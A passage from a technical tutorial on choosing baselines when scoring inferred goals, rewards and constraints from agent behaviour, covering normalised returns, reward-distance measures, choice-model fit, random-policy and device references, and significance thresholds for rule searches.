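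They recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) makes a similar comparison with a quantity it calls degradation:

degradation = max(T − max(average, zero, random), 0) / |T|

T is the return after training on the true reward. "Average" and "zero" are the returns after training on a constant reward, equal to the dataset's average or to zero, and "random" is the return of random actions. If T is 100, "average" is 80, "zero" is 60 and "random" is 5, the degradation is only 20%. If the expert also earns 100, training on the average reward gives a normalised return of 0.79, which might be mistaken for successful inference.

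An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), kept only tasks with a degradation above 25%, because a good return could be credited to a good reward only on those tasks. Five tasks remained, including two mazes and a traffic simulation. Someone who can't choose the task can still train on a constant reward and report how much the inferred reward improves the return. This seems to be the minimum for any claim based on returns, since random actions alone are too weak a comparison.

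### Returns of language-model agents

Researchers have recently used the same scale for language models that act as agents. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models make full use of their abilities when given a goal. They object that earlier measures, including MEG, treat weak performance as a lack of goal-directedness when the agent may simply lack the ability. Their score therefore replaces the expert with the best result that the agent's own abilities allow:

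goal-directedness = (return − random return) / (best return within its abilities − random return)

If the 80% mouse can't do better because its sense of smell is too poor, it is doing its best and scores 1 instead of 0.6.

The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but could learn the heights only through noisy measurements, which they could repeat. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size but always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. For the random return, they simulated picking two blocks at random.

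The random return is high in this task. Two blocks chosen at random from three make a tower 15 cm tall on average, while the best two make one of 16.25 cm. Random choice therefore achieves 92% of the best possible height with three blocks and 86% with five, so raw heights would make every model look competent. On the normalised scale, a model with perfect measurements would score 0.8 if its towers in the three-block task were on average 0.25 cm shorter than the best possible.

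Most models did not fully use their abilities. Many took fewer measurements when measuring height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and motivational prompts helped only a little. The tests were run in March and April 2025, so the results are for an older generation of models. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models and may have raised their scores.

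The upper end of this scale is harder to establish than the random end, because it requires the right list of abilities and a good simulation of how they combine. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated the model. The score measures how far the model pursues a given goal, rather than inferring the goal from behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more sceptical of behavioural scores in general. It accepts Amin and Singh's result that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by watching it in well-chosen environments, but considers the result's assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Those assumptions are that the agent acts optimally, the observer sees everything and the goal carries over perfectly to new environments.

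### Comparing two reward functions on random behaviour

Training a new agent for every candidate reward is slow and, as the maze results show, unreliable. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between two reward functions that requires no training. The scorer records the state transitions of an agent acting at random, then compares the rewards that the two functions assign to those transitions.

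A direct comparison of the numbers would find differences that don't matter. One is scale. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a long run these additions cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they never change which policy is optimal. EPIC removes them by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

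C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently. If ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over the sampled transitions, the distance is

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite rewards and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. A constant reward becomes zero everywhere in the standard form, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined, and the scorer has to exclude it beforehand.

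Gleave and colleagues tested whether the result depends on which agent produces the transitions. In the maze task, they measured the distance between several rewards and the true reward, using transitions from a random agent, an expert and a mixture of both. The last column gives the return of an agent trained on each reward. An agent trained on the true reward earned −5.19.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return |
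|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and each distance varies by less than a factor of two. Two alternative distances in the same study were far more sensitive to the choice of transitions. Under one of them, the states-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference-based one on random transitions, but only twice as far on expert transitions.

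The last row shows how random sampling can fail. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The random agent rarely gets there and the expert has no reason to go. On random transitions, Mirage therefore seems closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, yet an agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture revealed this problem, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal.

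The theory has the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. But the limit is proportional to a factor K, which is large when trained agents make transitions that are rare in the sample. If a trained agent always makes a particular transition at some step, and only one in 10,000 sampled transitions is of that kind, K is at least 10,000 and the guarantee is of little use. Rare events caused a similar problem when estimating the random satisfaction rate.

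Another problem is that the standard form draws states independently, so it includes impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such moves, so its values there are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can reverse a ranking. In a simulated robot arm task, agents trained on a reward learned from labels had a return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for a reward learned from preferences. On random transitions, EPIC nevertheless put the reward learned from preferences closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182, and the ranking was also reversed on expert transitions.

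Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are at least roughly possible. It ranked the two rewards correctly on both random and expert transitions, but its distances were much larger on expert ones. The better reward was 0.050 from the truth on random transitions and 0.184 on expert transitions, while the worse reward was at 0.064 and 0.251. The better reward's distance on expert transitions is larger than the worse reward's on random ones, so distances are comparable only if they come from the same sampling policy. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD handles noise poorly where all nearby transitions earn almost the same reward.

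*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the method to samples that contain few of the possible transitions. *STARC* (2023) argues that the guarantee should limit the share of the attainable reward that an agent might lose, and proves that EPIC does not limit this share. It also proves that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a clear distance between two rewards need not mean different behaviour.

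## Choosing a reference other than uniform random actions

An agent can score higher than the uniform random policy without pursuing any goal, simply by repeating a favourite action or reacting in a regular way to whatever is in front of it. A scorer who suspects that such a pattern explains the behaviour can use it as the reference, so that a rule gets credit only for what the pattern leaves unexplained.

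### The agent's own action frequencies

Economists who model choices, such as whether commuters take the car, the bus or the train, typically report fit against one of two references. Mokhtarian (2016), in *Discrete choice models’ ρ2*, calls them the equally-likely model and the market-share model. The equally-likely model gives every option the same probability, like the uniform random policy. The market-share model gives each option the share of choices it received in the data. Economists also call it the constants-only model, because it has one constant per option and ignores prices, travel times and everything else that varies from choice to choice. The usual measure of fit is

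ρ² = 1 − LL(model) / LL(reference)

where LL is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed choices.

In *rho square*, a thread on a forum for users of choice-modelling software, Stephane and LianEnaLiu discuss a model with a log-likelihood of −1828.9. A baseline that gives every option an equal share has a log-likelihood of −2145.59, and one that uses the observed shares has −2097.69. The model therefore gains 317 nats over equal shares but 269 over observed shares, and switching to the observed-shares baseline lowers ρ² from 0.148 to 0.128. About 15% of the gain over equal shares came from some options being more popular than others.

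For a recorded agent, the counterpart of the market-share model is a policy that ignores the situation and samples each action as often as the agent took it. The table compares this reference with a uniform guess for three mice that look for cheese on their left or right. Scores are in nats per choice. For the first two mice, the cheese is on each side equally often.

| Mouse | Goal | Gain over a uniform guess | Gain over its own frequencies |
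|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is | Be on the right | 0.19 | 0 |
| The same mouse | Get the cheese | 0 | −0.19 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Get the cheese | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes to the cheese, which is on the right 80% of the time | Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The goal "be on the right" predicts the first mouse's moves 0.19 nats better than a uniform guess, the same gain as for the second mouse, which follows the cheese 80% of the time. But the first mouse's own action frequencies predict its moves equally well, so the goal adds nothing to them. The second mouse goes left and right equally often, so its frequencies match a uniform guess and its gain is still 0.19 nats.

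In the first row, the stricter reference may have removed a mere habit. If the mouse turns right by reflex, crediting it with a goal would be a mistake. But the mouse may instead like the right-hand side, perhaps because it is warmer. Then "be on the right" is the correct goal, and the reference has removed it. Recordings from one maze cannot distinguish between these explanations. An observer could start the mouse facing the opposite way, so that the warm side is on its left, and see whether it still turns right.

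The second row shows that this score can be negative, unlike MEG. The frequencies fit the mouse's bias to the right, but a model that cares only about cheese cannot. A scorer can avoid this unfairness by giving the goal-based model the same constants as the reference, as economists normally do. In the fourth row, the mouse went right more often only because the cheese was there more often, so part of the reduction has nothing to do with habit. If the cheese had always been on the right, the goal-based model would have fit the behaviour no better than the mouse's frequencies, so an experimenter who plans to use this reference should vary where the cheese is placed.

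The same reference works for specifications, with a simulated agent that draws actions at the recorded frequencies. Suppose the agent in the hazard example can only move or wait, and waiting is always safe. The uniform random agent moves on half its steps, so its 10% chance of touching the hazard per step implies a 20% chance per move. If the demonstrator moved on only one step in ten, an agent with its frequencies would touch the hazard on 2% of steps and avoid it for ten steps 82% of the time. Five safe ten-step demonstrations would then score 1.01 nats for "never touch the hazard", down from 5.27 with the uniform reference. The lower score can again be read in two ways, because an agent that wants to avoid a hazard may well do so by waiting.

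Few recordings make this reference too hard to beat, because the scorer estimates the frequencies from the behaviour that the goal has to explain. After one recorded choice, the chosen action has a frequency of 100% and no goal can improve on that. The manual for Apollo, a program for estimating choice models, gives a corrected formula for a model with K fitted parameters and J options:

adjusted ρ² = 1 − (LL(model) − K + J − 1) / LL(observed shares)

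The model's score falls by one nat for each fitted parameter and rises by J − 1 nats because the reference also has J − 1 fitted shares (the last share follows from the others). Estimating the frequencies from separate recordings would avoid the problem. A scorer could also estimate them from other mice, which would remove the effect of a habit common to all mice but keep the effect of an individual's preference.

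Frequencies are also harder to use as a reference when the available actions change. Greene (2018) points out in *R2 Mc Fadden and other R2 in NLOGIT?* that sample shares alone do not give the constants-only likelihood unless everyone has the same options. A table of overall frequencies would assign probability to actions that the cleaning robot can't take once its battery is dead. The scorer has to fit one constant per action instead and rescale the probabilities over the actions available in each state. The uniform guess needs no fitting. According to the documentation for *gof*, a function that computes ρ², the function's equal-shares reference is exact even when people choose from sets of different sizes.

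### A random policy drawn once and kept

The uniform random policy draws a new action every time it returns to a state, but many aimless systems don't. A program with arbitrary settings does the same thing whenever it is in the same situation, so a better model of it is a policy that picks one action at random for each state and always repeats it.

Suppose an agent visits a state with two actions, left and right, ten times and goes left every time. If the reference draws a random action at each visit, the probability of ten lefts is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it draws a random policy once and keeps it, the probability is 1/2, because the first action determines the other nine. A rule that predicts "always left here" therefore has only 0.69 nats of evidence in its favour under the second reference, compared with 6.93 under the first. If the agent had instead visited ten different two-action states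 once each, both references would give 6.93 nats.

Drawing a new random action at each visit, rather than drawing a random policy once and keeping it, raises the scores of rules about avoiding things and lowers the scores of rules about reaching things. If a run has ten visits and going right touches the hazard, new random actions satisfy "never touch the hazard" in one run out of 1,024, so a single successful demonstration scores 6.93 nats. If going left reaches the goal instead, they satisfy "reach the goal at least once" in all but one run out of 1,024, so a successful demonstration scores 0.001 nats. A random policy drawn once and kept satisfies either rule half the time, so both score 0.69 nats regardless of the number of visits.

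This reference also changes what counts as a new demonstration. In an environment without chance, a fixed policy always repeats the same actions from the same starting position, so the second and third of the cleaning robot's identical recordings add no evidence against the reference, whereas information gain would count the same behaviour three times.

A fixed policy is too rigid for most real agents, since a single exception among the ten visits gives it probability zero. A compromise is to draw the probability of going left at random, once, and then let the agent act on that probability at every visit. This is equivalent to predicting each action with probability

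(m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of earlier visits to the state and m is the number of those visits on which the agent took that action. Ten lefts in a row then have probability 1/11, which leaves 2.40 nats for the rule. Nine lefts and one right, in a given order, have probability 1/110, which is small but not zero.

### Policies that are optimal for random rewards

A random policy drawn once and kept fixed is still incompetent. It may walk into a wall forever or move back and forth between two squares. An agent with almost any goal would do better, so a specific goal can beat this reference just because the agent is competent. To remove that advantage, a scorer can draw many reward functions at random and compute an optimal policy for each, which gives a reference group of competent agents with arbitrary goals.

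Suppose an agent can stay where it starts or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, in any of which it can then stay forever. A random policy leaves the start half the time and picks each room equally often, so it ends up in room 7 with probability 1/18. If the start and the nine rooms have random rewards, a patient agent goes to the best of the ten places, which is room 7 with probability 1/10. An agent that goes to room 7 therefore provides 2.89 nats of evidence for that goal over a random policy, but only 2.30 over a random goal. The difference of 0.59 nats is evidence that the agent has some goal, since patient agents with random goals leave the start 90% of the time and random policies only 50%.

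Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use such groups to measure whether a policy looks goal-directed without naming the goal. They sample policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for each state and keeps it.
- Uniform reward sampling draws each reward uniformly between −1 and 1, then takes an optimal policy.
- Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some states or transitions, leaves the rest at or near zero, then takes an optimal policy.

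The score G is the probability of the observed policy under one sampling method divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Adding up all the reward functions that favour a policy is infeasible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which of the two methods produced a policy. If the training set contains equal numbers of policies from each method and the classifier gives a probability c for the more goal-directed one, then G = c/(1 − c). For example, c = 0.8 gives G = 4, or ln G ≈ 1.39 nats.

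They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, one of which always let the agent stay put. How rarely a policy stayed put best predicted whether it was optimal for some reward, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the states it passed through. A small neural network did hardly better than logistic regression on these features, and combining features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

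When Xu and Rivera made the transition probabilities random too and computed optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards, the most common policy came up only one to three times. Optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so uniform reward sampling was nearly the same reference as uniform policy sampling. However, ten states and four actions allow about a million deterministic policies, so 10,000 draws would reveal only strong clustering. Competence is recognisable only in a structured environment, where some actions, such as staying put or running out of charge, are bad for most goals.

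The larger test used Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. A classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then damaged some trained policies by changing 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifier's rating hardly changed. They concluded that it was measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays in one place, and call these tests inconclusive. The reference may still be sound, but a classifier can separate two groups of policies by a feature that has little to do with goals.

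They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned some copies on every token of a text and others on one or ten random tokens, as rough equivalents of dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations for one set of maths problems distinguished the two groups on another set. This shows that the training signal has a detectable effect on the activations, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal.

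Xu and Rivera consider uniform policy sampling "a very poor baseline" for highly coherent policies. The classifier finds them too easy to recognise, so its outputs bunch up close to 1, where small errors matter a great deal. An output of 0.999 corresponds to 6.9 nats and 0.9999 to 9.2. They suggest using a chain of references, each close to the next:

P(sparse) / P(random policy) = [P(sparse) / P(random reward)] × [P(random reward) / P(random policy)]

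The contributions of the two factors add when expressed in nats. The second factor measures whether the policy is optimal for some reward, and the first measures whether that reward is likely to be sparse. But in the small environments studied, the available features and classifiers were not good enough to estimate the first factor.

### Devices that react without a goal

A scorer may doubt that an agent has any goal. A falling stone reaches the ground, but wanting to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares goals with "devices", which respond to their inputs according to a fixed table. A thermostat can be described about equally simply as a device that starts heating when the room is too cold or as an agent that wants the room at a certain temperature. For the neural network that picks AlphaGo's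 moves in Go, the goal of winning is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

In their tests, Orseau and colleagues compare how well agents and devices predict the path of a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. They give agents and devices equal prior probabilities. The device can react only to the type of cell in front of it and its own last action, which gives 24 contexts. It predicts each action with probability (m + 1)/(n + 4), the four-action version of the compromise formula above, with n and m counted separately for each context. The agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and the calculation averages over goals and values of ε.

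A path of ten steps along an empty corridor towards a balloon has a probability of 1/4¹⁰, or 13.86 nats, under a uniform guess among four actions. The device model gives it a probability of 1/286, or 5.66 nats, because the context is the same at every step. If these are the best moves for only one balloon, the agent model gives the path a probability of 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for ten best actions out of ten, or 3.78 nats. The agent model is therefore only 1.9 nats better than the device model, which with equal priors gives an 87% probability of an agent. Its 10.1-nat advantage over a uniform guess would make the evidence look overwhelming.

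The table gives the cost in nats of several paths in their tests. Lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Acts uniformly at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

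The slow path to the balloon is nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The device reference is also useful in the opposite case, the circling triangle. The triangle's path is highly regular, so a scorer who compared it only with random actions would find plenty of structure to explain, even though none of that structure requires a goal.

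In the last row, the triangle acted uniformly at random, yet it gets a 92% probability of being a device because agents and devices were the only candidates. The uniform random policy would have had a log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than either candidate's. Adding that policy as a third candidate with the same prior would give it about 95% of the probability. A device reference therefore works best alongside the uniform one rather than as a replacement.

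The result also depends on which hypotheses each side may include. "Avoid walls" might describe the second path, but the list of goals had only the four balloons, so that goal was never compared with the device explanation. For an agent that must keep one goal throughout, the loss on the switching path is 92.1 nats, which would classify the triangle as a device. The triangle is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allow goals to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t.

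Giving the device more contexts can improve or worsen its predictions. If it could react to its exact position, it would have no earlier data for a position until it returned there, so on a path without repeated positions it would do no better than a uniform guess. Allowing every computable device makes the baseline too strong, because some of those devices compute what an agent would do, and the extra length needed to describe an agent that way stays below a fixed limit however long the recording is. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising devices for computing time to limit this effect.

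### An agent that already has a known task

Often the observer knows the main task and wants to find an additional rule. For example, the observer may know that a delivery robot is trying to reach its destination, but not whether it also avoids certain areas. Random actions are a poor reference here because a robot heading for its destination would differ from them even if it avoided nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead compares the demonstrations with an agent that pursues the known task and obeys no further constraint.

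In environments without chance, their reference agent follows a path ξ with probability proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the path's total reward for the task and β, as in MEG, sets how strongly the agent favours reward. Adding a constraint removes the paths that break it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining paths had total probability q before the constraint was added, each demonstration among them becomes 1/q times as probable. The best constraint removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. For n demonstrations, the gain in log-likelihood is n ln(1/q). This is the same formula as information gain when every demonstration satisfies the rule, except that q is now calculated from the task-pursuing agent.

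Suppose an agent can reach the goal in eight steps by crossing a hazard or in ten by going around it, and each step reduces the reward by one point. With β = 1, the reference agent goes around in only 12% of its runs, so five demonstrations that go around give the rule "never touch the hazard" a score of 10.6 nats. A rule against touching a second hazard, in a far corner off both routes, scores zero because an agent heading for the goal would have missed it anyway. A reference agent that took uniform random actions might well touch both hazards, and both rules would then score above zero.

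In Scobee and Sastry's simulation, agents travelled from the bottom left corner of a 9-by-9 grid to the bottom right, and the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations contained that move, but the program did not infer the ban, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway. A uniform random agent with eight available moves would avoid it for eight steps only 34% of the time. Against that reference, 100 demonstrations without the move would score about 107 nats, but nearly all of that would be evidence that the agents were heading right, which was already known.

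The program therefore missed a true constraint. The omission is reasonable, since the demonstrations contain almost no evidence for the constraint, but an engineer who copies the inferred rules into a robot with a different destination would leave out a constraint that matters there.

The reference can be a generic task, which is a simplified assumption such as reaching the goal in the shortest time, or a baseline task learned from earlier recordings of the same kind of behaviour. In a second test, Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from people walking across an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers crossing it with an obstacle on the floor. The program found the obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. Learning the reference from recordings is safer than assuming it, because if people naturally kept to one side of an empty room, a program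 that used the shortest path as its reference would infer an obstacle that wasn't there.

The reference also specifies how closely the agent pursues the task. In the two-route example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the score from 10.6 to 4.0 nats, because a detour is weaker evidence of a constraint when the agent often takes detours anyway. Scobee and Sastry assume that the known reward already has the right scale. An observer who cannot calibrate this scale on other recordings should report the score for several values of β.

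The strictest rule still scores highest, so Scobee and Sastry guard against overfitting by adding only one state, action or feature at a time and stopping when the next addition would improve the fit too little. They found more false constraints when they lowered the stopping threshold and fewer when they used more demonstrations. Their method also requires every demonstration to obey each constraint it adds, so one careless step across the hazard would exclude the true rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same objective with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints. Later work such as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also assumes that the environment and the task without its constraints are known.

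### Matching the reference to the question

The reference should be the explanation the scorer wants to rule out. A stricter reference is not necessarily better, because it also rules out something that could be one of the demonstrator's real aims.

| Question | Reference | What the scorer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is this more than aimless variation? | Uniform random policy | The available actions |
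| Does the agent respond to its situation, or does it just favour some actions? | Its own action frequencies | Enough recordings, in varied situations |
| Could a fixed but arbitrary policy do this by luck? | A random policy drawn once and kept | A record of which states recur |
| Does this goal explain more than competence in general? | Policies optimal for random rewards | A model of the environment and a distribution of rewards |
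| Does the behaviour call for a goal at all? | Devices | A list of what a device can react to |
| Does the agent follow a further rule while doing a known task? | A policy for that task | The task's reward, and how closely the agent pursues it |

The ten steps along the corridor show how much the score for one recording can change with the reference. The goal of reaching the balloon gains 10.1 nats over the uniform random policy, and the same over a random policy drawn once and kept, because the triangle never visits a position twice. It gains 1.9 nats over a device. It scores −3.8 nats against the triangle's own frequencies, which predict the steps perfectly because the triangle only ever moved in one direction. If the observer already knew that the triangle was heading for the balloon, the goal would be the reference and would gain nothing.

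None of these numbers is the correct score on its own. A psychologist who suspects that a mouse has a turning habit needs a reference based on action frequencies, and should record the mouse in several mazes so that a habit and a goal predict different moves. An engineer who programmed a robot's destination needs a reference based on the known task, and would learn little from knowing that the robot does better than random actions. If the rival explanation is that the agent learned some other goal, the best reference is a policy for that goal, provided the scorer knows what that goal is.

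## Testing whether a result survives a change of baseline

Changing the baseline moved the balloon goal's score from 10.1 nats to −3.8. It would have lowered every rival goal's score by the same 13.9 nats, so their ranking would not have changed. In other cases a new baseline puts a different candidate first, and a scorer can work out in advance when this may happen.

### When a new baseline can change the ranking

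Subtracting a baseline can change a ranking only if the baseline differs between candidates. In MEG, the baseline is the same for every candidate, because MacDermott and colleagues subtract the log-probability of a uniform guess, which depends on the number of decisions and the number of actions but not on the reward function. With ten decisions among four actions, this adds 13.9 nats to every reward function's score. Comparing scores with this baseline shows whether the best reward function beats a guess, but doesn't change which one is best.

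The random satisfaction rate differs between rules, so changing the reference can reverse their ranking. In the hazard example, the uniform reference gives the hazard rule 5.27 nats and the goal rule 4.57. When the demonstrator moved on only one step in ten, a reference that moved equally rarely lowered the hazard rule's score to 1.01. If waiting also never reaches the goal, the same reference raises the goal rule's score to 11.74, because an agent that moves on one step in ten reaches the goal within ten steps in only 9.6% of runs. Net violation cost can also reverse a ranking, because random actions have a different cost under each rule.

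Information gain changes the ranking because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues build their model of the demonstrator out of random behaviour. A different reference therefore gives a different model of the demonstrator. The same can happen with reward functions. MEG's policies are as random as possible for the average reward they earn, so they stay as close as they can to the uniform random policy. A scorer could keep them close to a habit μ instead. For a single choice, the model is then

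π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(β · reward)

Suppose that mice in general turn right 80% of the time. One particular mouse always goes right when the cheese is on the right, and goes right 60% of the time when the cheese is on the left. The cheese is on each side equally often. The table gives the gain in nats per choice for two possible goals:

| Use of the reference | Be on the right | Get the cheese |
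|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy in the models and subtracted | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Uniform policy in the models, habit subtracted | 0 | −0.11 |
| Habit in the models and subtracted | 0 | 0.12 |

With uniform policies, "be on the right" scores higher than going to the cheese because the mouse turned right 80% of the time and went to the cheese only 70% of the time. Subtracting the habit lowers both scores equally, so it cannot change which goal scores higher. Once the habit is part of the models, a preference for the right explains nothing more, while the cheese explains why the mouse turned left only when the cheese was there. An observer who wants to know whether a habit affects the choice between goals should therefore include it in the models.

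### The list of actions

The uniform random policy depends on how the scorer lists the actions. Suppose an agent always has four actions, one of which touches the hazard. A random agent avoids the hazard for ten steps with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056, so each safe ten-step demonstration provides 2.88 nats of evidence for "never touch the hazard". If the software lists each of the three safe actions twice, perhaps because a button and a menu item do the same thing, the random agent picks the hazard with probability 1/7 and avoids it for ten steps with probability (6/7)¹⁰, or 0.214. The evidence falls to 1.54 nats per demonstration, although neither the environment nor the demonstrator has changed. Listing only the hazardous action twice would instead raise it to 5.11 nats.

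Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If travellers choose at random between a car and a red bus, half of them take the bus. If the company paints half of its buses blue and a model counts them as a separate option, the model predicts that two thirds will take a bus. Duplicates can also make a mouse appear to have a goal when it has none. Suppose a mouse goes left and right equally often, but "right" has two names and its right turns are divided evenly between them. A uniform choice among the three names goes left only a third of the time, so the mouse seems to prefer the left, and MEG gives the goal "be on the left" a score of 0.06 nats per choice.

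A scorer can remove exact duplicates by merging actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. For near-duplicates, such as two slightly different speeds, the scorer must judge which differences matter. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that recording decisions or outcomes in finer detail may change MEG. Recomputing the score with a coarser and a finer list of actions is a useful check, and a lead that disappears under either is best treated as unproven. A reference based on the agent's own action frequencies avoids part of the problem. Listing one action under two names splits its frequency between them, so the total chance of touching the hazard stays the same.

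### Searching among many candidates

A high score means less if the observer has tried many rules. If each random run satisfies a rule with probability q, then n random runs all satisfy it with probability qⁿ. When every demonstration satisfies a rule, its information gain is n ln(1/q), so

chance of satisfying the rule by luck in all n runs = qⁿ = exp(−score)

Suppose that each of the 930 candidate rules in the lava and water experiment had a random satisfaction rate of 0.3. Five random demonstrations would all satisfy a given rule with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, so on average about 2.3 of the 930 rules would fit all five demonstrations of an agent with no aim. Each of these rules would score 6.02 nats, which looks like good evidence on its own.

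With K candidates, the expected number of rules that reach a score of S by luck is at most K · exp(−S). This falls below 1 when

S > ln K

With K = 930 candidates, the threshold is 6.8 nats. To keep the chance of one or more false finds below 5%, the score must exceed ln(K/0.05), which is 9.8 nats. A rule with a random rate of 0.3 would need nine successful demonstrations to reach that. The same thresholds hold when some demonstrations violate the rule because, by the Chernoff bound, the probability of a satisfaction rate that far above the random rate is at most exp(−score).

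The threshold also has a Bayesian meaning. Suppose an observer gives random behaviour a prior probability of one half and divides the other half equally among K rules. A rule is then more probable than random behaviour when its score exceeds ln K.

In the hazard example, the observer considered only two rules, and both pass the stricter threshold of ln(2/0.05), or 3.7 nats. If the hazard rule had come from a search through 930 candidates, its 5.27 nats would not reach even the lower threshold for that many candidates. The joint rule "never touch the hazard and reach the goal", with 9.43 nats, would pass the lower threshold but narrowly miss the stricter one.

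K is the number of rules that the search could have returned, which may be much larger than the number it scored. In the lava and water experiment, the program computed the random rate for 172 rules, but it skipped the others only because they could not win, so K is still 930. Rules that a researcher tried by hand and dropped also count toward K.

The rule "do exactly what one of these five runs did", which scored about 61 nats on a grid with four moves, also fails when K is counted honestly. An observer who would accept this rule for the recorded runs would have accepted the corresponding rule for any other five. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose five ten-step sequences from the million or so possible ones, so ln K is 64.5, which is more than the rule scored.

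### Running the whole search on random behaviour

Counting candidates works less well when many of them overlap. If 900 of the 930 rules were different ways of writing the same requirement, they would all succeed or fail together, and ln 930 would be too strict. Counting is impossible when a program adjusts a neural network to find the best reward function. Net violation cost has a further problem, because it is not in nats and exp(−score) has no meaning for it. In all these cases, the scorer can run the search on random behaviour and see how well it does:

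1. Simulate as many random trajectories as there are demonstrations, with the same starting points and lengths.
2. Run the complete search on them, with the same candidates, settings and number of restarts.
3. Record the best score it finds.
4. Repeat this B times and count the b runs whose best score is at least as good as the one from the real demonstrations.
5. Report (b + 1)/(B + 1) as the probability of doing so well by luck.

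If none of 99 searches on random behaviour matches the real score, the p-value is 1%. Each search has to repeat every choice the researcher made after looking at the data. Someone who added a clause to the grammar because the first results looked odd would have to do the same for the random trajectories, which is a good reason to fix the grammar in advance.

The check takes little compute for information gain, because a rule's random satisfaction rate does not depend on the demonstrations. Computing the rate for all 930 rules takes about six minutes, at 0.4 seconds each, and every further search can reuse the results. In CleaningWorld, one search using the action-based violation cost took over nine hours, so 99 more would take about 38 days on the same computer. With a method this slow, a scorer could run ten or twenty searches, which would at least show the typical best score when there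 is no rule to find.

In CleaningWorld, four different rules scored far better than random actions, so all four would probably pass this test, and it would not help choose between them. To check how secure the winner's lead is, the scorer can resample the recorded demonstrations with replacement and count how often the same rule wins. This requires varied recordings, because the cleaning robot's three identical ones would produce the same winner every time. The scorer should also repeat the search on trajectories from a second reference, such as a simulated agent with the demonstrator's action frequencies.

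### Random consumers in economics

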